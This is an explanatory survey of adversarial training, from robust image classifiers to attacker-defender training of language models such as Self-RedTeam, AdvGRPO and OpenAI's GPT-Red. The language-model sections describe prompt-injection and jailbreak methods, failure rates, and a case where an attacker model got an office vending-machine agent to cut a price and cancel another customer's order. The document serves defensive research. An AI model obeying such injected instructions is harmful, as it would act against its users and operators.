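Losing fragile features can help when a network learns a new task. Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman et al., 2020) compared ordinary and robust networks adapted in this way to 12 classification tasks, as well as to finding objects in a picture and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet, so choosing a network by ImageNet accuracy alone would often have meant choosing the worse starting point. But adversarial training needs several times as much computation per update, so a fair choice would also depend on what ordinary training could achieve with that extra computation.

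Training on attacked pictures can even improve accuracy on the original task. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that mixing attacked and unaltered pictures hurt accuracy because of batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread across a batch. If a signal averages 1 for unaltered pictures and 3 for attacked ones, normalising an equal mixture subtracts 2 from both, so neither group's average becomes zero.

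The AdvProp training method gives attacked pictures their own normalisation layers, while attacked and ordinary pictures share the rest of the network. After training, the developer discards the extra layers. AdvProp raised a large network's accuracy by 0.7% on ImageNet, 6.5% on pictures with artificial corruption such as blur, 7.0% on unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and 4.8% on pictures repainted in other styles. Larger networks benefited more. None of these tests involves an attacker, so the gains are evidence of better generalisation but not of robustness to attack.

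The extra computation may matter more than the extra accuracy. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a version of AdvProp with five-step attacks reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet using seven times as much computation as ordinary training, but only 66.8% using the same amount. The paper introduces a faster version designed to keep the benefits.

Training against some attacks doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the most damaging of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture. Its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% with extra unlabelled pictures. Real objects appear at different angles and positions, so learning to cope with these changes also helps on ordinary pictures.

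The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also mentions reported gains from adversarial training on tasks that combine images and text, such as answering questions about an image. The models in those studies are far smaller than current vision-language models, which are trained on many more images and may benefit less.

### Changes that robust classifiers handle worse

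Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore a particular set of changes, but this can make it more sensitive to others. In Croce and colleagues' fog test, for example, the ordinary classifier did much better than the robust ones. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Yin and colleagues, who found in 2019 that training on small pixel changes has different effects on how networks handle fine detail and broad patterns, and makes them worse at handling the broad patterns. Fog disrupts these patterns by changing brightness and contrast smoothly over large areas, and training against tiny pixel changes gives the network little practice at recognising pictures altered in this way.

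## Does training against an attacker make language models robust?

Training a language model against an attacker makes it much more resistant to attacks like those it trained on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on one kind of attack by the model that helped train it, and failed only about one time in 2,000. There is less evidence that this training protects against new kinds of attack, and someone who can try thousands of times may still succeed even if the failure rate is very low.

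The approach resembles the min-max training of image classifiers, but it is harder to apply to text. An attacker who changes each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 usually leaves the correct label unchanged. With text, an attacker can reword a request in countless ways, and deciding whether the reply is harmful takes judgement.

### Roles and rewards

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. In each round, the attacker receives a request and rewrites it, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate judge model then decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.

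The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply. To keep it from refusing everything, Liu and colleagues add a second reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The table shows the defender's total if each reward is worth one point.

| Request | Reply | Reward for safety | Reward for refusing only when appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
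| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that can tell harmless requests from harmful ones averages 2. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score, plus a reward for preserving the intent of the original request.

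A defender that uses tools also has to finish the user's task. Suppose an assistant is summarising a user's email and one message contains a prompt injection. The assistant should ignore the injected instruction and still write the summary. If it stopped whenever it saw something suspicious, anyone could disable it by sending an email. OpenAI therefore rewards its defenders for completing the original task as well as for resisting the attack.

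Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of their game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would always use it, so no such prompt can exist. But "safe" here means that the judge model rates the reply as safe, and the proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

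### Learning attackers and fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues measured what a learning attacker adds by comparing self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. They also fine-tuned some versions to imitate the model's own earlier replies to harmless requests. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful reply. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that looked dangerous.

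| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 47.8% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 27.6% | 54.2% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 17.2% | 53.7% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks and fine-tuning | 43.2% | 25.1% | 45.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play and fine-tuning | 24.0% | 13.8% | 39.6% | 80.6% |

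Liu and colleagues' headline result is a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak. That figure compares self-play with fine-tuning to training against fixed attacks without fine-tuning, so it includes the benefit of fine-tuning. Self-play reduces attack success by 44% when both versions have fine-tuning and by 23% when neither does.

Some of the remaining gain may come from greater caution. With fine-tuning, the self-play model failed to answer 19.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 10.6% for the model trained on fixed attacks. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded only 6.2% of the time against another self-play model, trained without private reasoning, but that model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests.

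The model trained on fixed attacks learned to withstand those attacks almost perfectly but did worse than the self-play model on most of the safety tests. A developer who looked only at its success during training would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

Both kinds of safety training also made the model worse at following instructions. On the IFEval test, the share of prompts it handled correctly fell from 73.8% to 59.2% after self-play with fine-tuning, and to 58.4% after training on fixed attacks with fine-tuning. The loss therefore seems to come from something the two methods share rather than from the attacker's learning. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

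### Separate attackers and defenders

If a single model plays both attacker and defender, the released model has also learned to write attacks. Liu and colleagues consider this risk small, partly because the defender resists nearly all of those attacks. They also found that the shared model sometimes refused to play the attacker. Using two models avoids both problems but takes more computation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, trains two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker first trains alone, so that the defender doesn't win nearly every early contest. They then take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges their output. The defender scores highly for giving little help with harmful requests and detailed help with harmless ones.

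Attacking appears to be a skill that models have to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models whose safety training had been undone were often poor attackers. The best attacker they trained succeeded on 90% to 91% of harmful objectives against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns. It succeeded on 82% to 93% of objectives against three models it had never trained against.

The next table compares defenders that all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. AdvGame is another two-model method, introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The first four columns of figures show attack success rates, the share of harmful test prompts that succeeded.

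| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

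AdvGRPO greatly improved the defender on all four tests, but AdvGame did clearly better on WildJailbreak and DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that AdvGRPO did worse on DAN because its attacker converged on a narrow set of approaches. They took the figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from the AdvGame paper, so small differences may reflect how each team ran its tests. They also didn't train a defender on fixed attacks for comparison, so their results can't establish how much of the improvement came from using an attacker that learns.

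How much ordinary ability the defender loses depends on the test. The defender trained against the larger attacker scored 73.3% on MMLU, compared with 73.5% before training, and followed instructions as well as before. But the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests it answered in WildJailbreak fell by 10.4 percentage points. On XSTest, another set of such requests, the share fell by only 2 points, compared with 14.4 for AdvGame.

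Liu's and Bullwinkel's teams tested their defenders on existing sets of prompts, not against an attacker that could optimise against the finished defender. *MAGIC*, which also trains an attacker and a defender together, recommends testing models against threats that adapt. Earlier results described in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) show why this is needed. Adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, despite original reports of near-zero failure rates.

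### GPT-Red

OpenAI applied attacker-defender training on a much larger scale. Its attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It trained on two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, a message in the conversation is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in something the model reads while working, such as a webpage. GPT-Red also had some training on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to help with something it should refuse.

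OpenAI mostly built the training environments from tasks it already used to make its models more capable. In a typical round, the training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data. The attacker, GPT-Red, may alter one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can try draft attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. If automatic checks find that the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red gets no reward. The defender then continues its task from the point of the attack, and the training program updates both models based on how they did.

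In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses specific to each one.

A smaller experiment compared defenders trained against learning attackers with defenders trained against attackers that never changed. The defenders that faced learning attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections held out from training. This suggests that training the attacker helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because a trained attacker is also more skilled. Later versions of the attacker nearly always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, so this run shows little sign of the cycling that can undermine competitive training.

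GPT-Red became an effective attacker. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public competition that were unlike those in its training, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. Much of this advantage came from being able to try drafts on the target. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, and much better when it could revise. GPT-Red's training improved the results further. GPT-Red also got a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

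After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still revise its draft attacks, but its parameters no longer changed as the defender improved.

### Why the failure rates differ

OpenAI's best-known result is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Other tests of GPT-5.6 give much higher rates.

| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
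| GPT-Red's direct injections against Sol | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Below 4% of attempts |
| OpenAI's broader indirect tests of Sol | 3.77% of attempts |
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks held out from training | From 11% to nearly 50% |

The 3.77% figure comes from an August update reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In these tests, Sol failed about 75 times as often on indirect injections as on direct ones. Indirect injections are probably harder to resist because an agent has to use information from a webpage or email without obeying instructions in it.

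The highest failure rates come from deliberately difficult tests. In one, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Selecting strong attacks can greatly raise the failure rate. Suppose five of an attacker's 10,000 attempts succeed, a failure rate of 0.05%. If a tester keeps only the ten most promising attempts and these include the five that worked, the same model's failure rate is 50%. Other tests used kinds of work absent from the prompt-injection training, including agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

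A more capable model isn't necessarily more robust to these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship model, Terra as a lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. In the broader indirect tests, Sol failed slightly more often than Terra (3.32% of attempts) and Luna (2.94%).

### How far the results generalise

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. They show that GPT-5.6 resists many attacks that worked on earlier models. On one class of direct injection that GPT-Red had discovered, the failure rate was 94.8% for GPT-5.1 and 4.1% for GPT-5.6. But the two models differ in many other ways, so training against GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. A fairer test would compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks.

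OpenAI doesn't report training GPT-Red further, or training a new attacker, against the finished GPT-5.6. This matters because the repaired version of KataGo resisted the known attacks but lost to a retrained adversary. A language model may not be as fragile, but GPT-Red's failures against GPT-5.6 don't rule out a similar weakness. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 would be a much stronger test, especially if OpenAI also trained some attackers from scratch, which might find different strategies.

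The gains also don't seem to extend equally to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers updated versions released in August, reports that Sol and Luna resist jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. This isn't surprising, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test at the models' lowest reasoning settings and regards the results as provisional. The same document reports a perfect score for Sol on known prompt injections, but GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored between 99.8% and 100%, so that test was too easy to show much improvement.

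People outside OpenAI wrote some of the attacks it used to test GPT-5.6. The model resisted all the human-written attacks from the public competition; one apparent failure was a grading error. But OpenAI reran these existing attacks itself. Independent confirmation would require outsiders to write new attacks and test GPT-5.6 against them.

Safety training can help against one attack while leaving a model more vulnerable to another. In independent tests, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had undergone further reinforcement learning to make it safer. After this training, the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded within ten steps fell from 98% to 75% for one attack and from 86% to 83% for another, but rose from 36% to 67% for a third. They suggest that the third attack produces text unlike the ordinary language in the model's safety training. Qwen3-4B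 is much smaller than GPT-5.6 and was trained differently, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 has the same problem, but they are a reason for caution about new kinds of attack.

### Were capabilities unaffected?

In its announcement, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for excessive refusals. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying paper gives figures for these tests, so outsiders can't check how small a loss OpenAI could have detected.

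The claim is plausible, since the defenders earned rewards for finishing ordinary tasks and GPT-5.6's training also included a wide range of capability tasks. But the smaller studies show that a general claim like this can miss specific losses. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender and Liu and colleagues' model both kept their knowledge, but the first refused harmless requests more often and the second got worse at following instructions. A fair test would compare GPT-5.6 with a version that used the same computation to train on ordinary tasks instead of on resisting GPT-Red.

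### A thousand attempts

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The other figures in the table use the same formula.

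| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the failure rate per attempt to about 0.001%. That is one-fiftieth of Sol's rate on direct injections.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model always resists a certain attack, repeating it 1,000 times achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, and one who finds a reliable attack can reuse it on many people. A model that fails occasionally everywhere can also have the same average rate as one that fails every time in a few situations.

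These figures also don't measure how likely an attacker is to breach a real product, because OpenAI's test on the competition scenarios left out safeguards that operate outside the model. They could stop an attack that gets past the model or block someone who keeps trying. These safeguards matter a great deal when an attacker can make many attempts with little effort, for example by putting an instruction on a webpage that thousands of agents will read.

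### Attack and defence compute

A developer can respond to stronger attacks with more training, but attackers can also use more compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of both on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly in classification tasks such as detecting spam. They defined the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified examples that the model misclassifies under attack.

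Before adversarial training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they created 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Most image classifiers do worse, though some of these language tasks are fairly easy.

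Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computation because each round took longer. They were also more robust when the attacker could place its text in a slightly different position than in training. When the position changed more, no model's defence transferred reliably.

Attackers still gained more from extra computation. To describe the relationship, let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate. Over the range that Howe and colleagues studied, the relationship was roughly

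$$A\propto D^s,\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides spent four times as much, attacks would succeed more often.

The exponent describes how quickly attack and training computation grow, not which is larger. A developer trains a model once, while an attacker may have to repeat the attack for every target. Larger models also required more attack computation for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might gain the advantage if this trend continues, but it would have to hold well beyond the sizes they tested.

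Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much computation three attacks each needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of arithmetic operations. The success rate is the share of requests on which the attack worked within ten steps.

| Attack | Computation, 0.5B model | Computation, 7B model | Success rate, 0.5B model | Success rate, 7B model |
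|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Intermediate | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Cheapest | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Breaking the larger model took more computation in every case, but the two attacks that required less computation still succeeded almost as often. An attacker can choose the working method that requires the least computation, so the larger model's resistance to the most computationally demanding attack offers limited protection.

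Much of the extra computation needed to attack the larger model also comes from its size rather than from better defences. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 15 times as much computation. The most computationally demanding attack needed 20 times as much in total, which suggests that the attacker needed only slightly more steps. The tests didn't include models with more than seven billion parameters or attackers that adapted to a particular defence.

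Later training can also undo earlier gains in robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. After the model learned from example answers, the attack that used the fewest resources succeeded on 50% of requests. Its success rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers therefore need to repeat robustness tests after every later stage of training, even one unrelated to safety.

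## How strong and how varied should the adversary be?

A system learns most from contests that it could win or lose. If the adversary always wins, none of the system's attempts stands out as better than the rest, and if it always loses, the system is under no pressure to change. Developers can avoid both extremes by restraining the adversary, matching opponents by skill or choosing tasks of moderate difficulty. The evidence for avoiding the extremes is much stronger than for any particular difficulty in between.

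### When one side wins every contest

Disengagement is the loss of any learning signal when one side wins nearly every contest. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes how this happens when two populations coevolve. One population develops an adaptation that beats the other. If the adaptation spreads to every member before the other population develops a counter, the first population wins every contest. All members of a population then have the same score, so selection has no differences to act on.

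Both populations then change at random, which usually makes them worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) studied this in *Caring versus Sharing*, using a game called Counting Ones, in which each player is a string of 0s and 1s and the string with more 1s wins. If a string has 95 ones and 5 zeros, a mutation that flips a random digit is 19 times as likely to remove a 1 as to add a 1, so a nearly perfect population deteriorates once selection stops.

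Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward is simply pass or fail. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at either extreme. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result. With eight independent attempts, the probability of that is

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
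|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 5.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 92% |

The groups that remain still provide a strong signal, and a single success among eight attempts gets a weight of +2.65. But such groups are rare. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to produce one it can learn from. Larger groups help but don't fully solve this, since even with 64 attempts per group, 53% would contain no success.

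Disengagement does less damage here than in evolution. When all the results in a group are identical, the network's parameters stay the same instead of changing at random, so the developer wastes computing time but the model doesn't lose skill.

### Parasites that win less often

Coevolving tests normally reproduce more if they defeat more solutions, as Hillis's parasites did with sorting networks. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed rewarding moderate winners instead, a technique they call reduced virulence. A parasite's score $x$ is its number of wins divided by the number that the best parasite of its generation achieved. Its fitness is

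$$f=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

which is highest when $x=\lambda$. The programmer chooses $\lambda$, normally between 0.5 and 1.

| Wins, compared with the best parasite | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At $\lambda=1$, more wins always mean higher fitness. At 0.75, the best parasite loses a little fitness for winning too often, and at 0.5 its fitness is zero. If every parasite wins every contest, they all have the same fitness whatever the value of $\lambda$. But if a mutation produces a parasite that loses some contests, a lower $\lambda$ favours it, whereas ordinary selection would select against it.

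The technique was inspired by the way diseases can evolve to become less deadly. Cartlidge recounts that the myxoma virus killed more than 99% of infected rabbits after its release in Australia in 1950. Milder strains later became common, because a rabbit that survives longer gives mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. The analogy is loose, since milder viruses spread further without anyone's help, while a parasite in the algorithm benefits from losing only because the programmer rewards it. Cartlidge acknowledges that the biological inspiration doesn't give the technique a stronger theoretical basis than competing techniques have.

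*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) introduced reduced virulence and applied it to sorting networks and a simpler model. Cartlidge reports that it counteracted disengagement in simple and complex problems and outperformed the only known competing methods. However, no single virulence setting is best. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) points out that the risk of disengagement varies between problems and over time, and presents a program that adjusts virulence throughout training. The program was more efficient than a fixed setting on sorting networks and maze navigation.

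A full-strength adversary makes more sense when the two sides are evenly matched, because disengagement is then unlikely and restraint would hold back the parasites that expose the most flaws. A sorting network, for example, has to sort every list, including those that a restrained parasite would be unlikely to include.

Reducing parasites' virulence doesn't guarantee variety either, because a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one may still use the same trick every time. So Cartlidge also combined reduced virulence with techniques for maintaining diversity, and found that together they counteracted over-specialisation and the tendency to settle on mediocre solutions.

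### Milder attacks on pictures

Image classifiers can also benefit from milder attacks, because an untrained network may be unable to fit the most damaging pictures without losing much of its accuracy on ordinary ones. The classifier still has a learning signal even if every attack succeeds, since adversarial training gives it the correct label for each attacked picture.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues addressed this in 2020 in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Ordinary projected gradient descent keeps altering a picture to increase the classifier's error even after the classifier has got it wrong. Their method stops at or shortly after the first mistake. If the classifier fails after two steps early in training, it trains on a picture altered by only about two steps. As the classifier becomes more robust, it takes more steps to fool, so the attacks strengthen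 without a preset schedule.

In Zhang's tests, clean accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and robust accuracy was about the same. The benefit looks smaller on RobustBench, which tests models with a stronger set of attacks. It lists TRADES at 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy, and a version of TRADES trained with the milder attacks at 84.5% and 53.5%. Training with milder attacks doesn't seem to have harmed robustness, but on this evidence it didn't do much to reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

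### Hard tasks that can be solved

An adversary that designs tasks can easily win by making them impossible. If it earns a reward whenever a robot fails to get through a maze, it can wall off the exit. The robot then fails every time and learns nothing.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a solution called PAIRED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. It adds a second agent that attempts the same tasks as the learner. The task generator earns the difference between their scores, which estimates the learner's regret, or how much worse it did than it could have done. For a task $e$, with $\pi_A$ as the second agent's policy and $\pi_P$ as the learner's,

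$$\mathrm{regret}(e)=u(\pi_A,e)-u(\pi_P,e)$$

An invented example with three mazes shows the effect:

| Maze | Second agent succeeds | Learner succeeds | Reward for making the learner fail | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty | 98% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Several turnings | 80% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Exit walled off | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

A generator trained to maximise regret chooses the maze with several turnings instead of the walled-off maze it would choose if trained only to make the learner fail. Once the learner has mastered that maze, the regret shrinks and the generator moves on to harder mazes. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way did better in complicated, unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against a generator trained only to make them fail.

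The method depends on the second agent being better than the first at some tasks. If both agents fail in a maze that a better one could solve, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for producing that maze. Later methods estimate regret without a second agent, but Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues reported in *No Regrets* (2024) that those estimates tracked the learner's success rate rather than regret. Much of the training therefore took place on tasks the learner had already mastered. The researchers got better results in several pass-or-fail environments by choosing the tasks with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. This quantity also determines the variance of the reward.

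### Models that set their own problems

Developers can have a language model write its own training problems and reward it for writing ones of suitable difficulty. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the writer's main reward is $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, which is highest when $p=\tfrac12$. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. Its reward for writing a problem is $1-p$, or zero if it never solves the problem.

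| Solver's successes in eight attempts | Reward in R-Zero | Reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules avoid impossible and trivial problems, but they differ in which of the remaining problems they reward most. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to problems that the model can barely solve. If the true success rate is one in eight, about 34% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, so these problems waste more attempts than the ones R-Zero rewards most. They may still be worth using if the model learns the most from the hardest problems.

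Avoiding very hard problems makes sense for R-Zero because it has no answer key. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with that answer. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems became harder. When the solver's attempts disagree, the problem may be hard or badly worded. Absolute Zero avoids much of this trouble by setting problems about computer programs and running the programs to check the answers.

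Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, describe a successor called SPADE, which trains one model both to design environments aimed at the limit of its current ability and to solve them.

### Which opponent for a language model?

When answers can't simply be marked right or wrong, training can reward a model for giving a better answer than an opponent. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way against several other models. A judge model, Qwen3-14B, picked the better of two answers to the same request. The team saved the opponents' answers before training began, so the opponents stayed fixed and differed only in strength and style.

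The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after 500 training steps. In this test, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The last column corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weaker model | 37.6% | 35.7% |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% |
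| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Against Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| Against a changing mixture of three models | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| No opponent, with scores from a reward model | 49.0% | 37.4% |

The uncorrected win rates suggest that the weak opponent was much less useful than the strong ones. This is what we would expect from disengagement, since a 7-billion-parameter model should beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one most of the time. An opponent of equal strength also did well, with win rates between 44.5% and 49.2% over the run.

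But the corrected figures hardly support that explanation. After 300 steps, training against the weak opponent had worked better than training against any other, including the mixture. After 500 steps, the weak opponent did as well as the 14B and 32B models and better than the other two. Much of the apparent advantage of strong opponents may therefore have come from longer answers. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no reward to an answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, but that limit still allows much longer answers, especially against an opponent that writes at length.

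The mixture chooses opponents according to their Elo ratings. If the model has rating $R$ and opponent $k$ has rating $R_k$, the probability of choosing that opponent is proportional to $\exp(-|R-R_k|/T)$. A low $T$ favours the closest match and a high $T$ makes the choice nearly random. The model started at 1350 and its opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000, which gives these probabilities at the start:

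| T | Opponent rated 1400 | Opponent rated 1700 | Opponent rated 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| 200 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2000 | 38% | 33% | 28% |

The middle setting, $T=20$, produced the highest Elo rating of the three, but the model's win rate still fell from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900, when it was training only against Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's answers were fixed, which undercuts the team's explanation that the opponent deteriorated. The falling scores the team cites belong to another model that had trained against Qwen3-8B. More likely, long training against any one set of answers teaches a model to beat those answers at the expense of general quality.

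This is weak evidence for variety. The mixture beat the version with no opponent by only 2.2 points, or 0.6 after the correction for length, and the team doesn't report repeated runs or margins of error. The judge was also unreliable, at least on creative writing. When experts rated one of two pieces one point higher on a five-point scale, the judge agreed with them 55.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

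### Matching models in a pool

Hahn and colleagues let all the models in a pool improve together. Two models answer the same instruction, and the others score both answers from 1 to 10. Scores from models that have won more often carry more weight. A separate program chooses the instructions, favouring those that recently produced difficult contests with a suitable gap between the two scores. The method is named after Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond.

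The team tested four ways of pairing models in a pool of eight, using the MATH set of competition problems:

| Opponents | Training rounds | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched at first, then increasingly mismatched | 2 | 87.8% |
| Always as closely matched as possible | 2 | 87.5% |
| Mismatched at first, then increasingly close (the default) | 8 | 86.5% |
| Always as mismatched as possible | 2 | 86.1% |
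| No competition | None | 85.7% |

Constant mismatches scored lowest of the four pairings, as one would expect if models learn little from lopsided contests. But the best and worst pairings differ by only 1.7 percentage points, and the study's margin of error for scores like these is about two points either way. Training with the default pairing also ran for four times as many rounds as with the others, so the scores aren't directly comparable. It is even uncertain whether competing helped at all, because the best untrained model in the pool scored 86.3% elsewhere in the study, higher than the model trained in the most mismatched contests.

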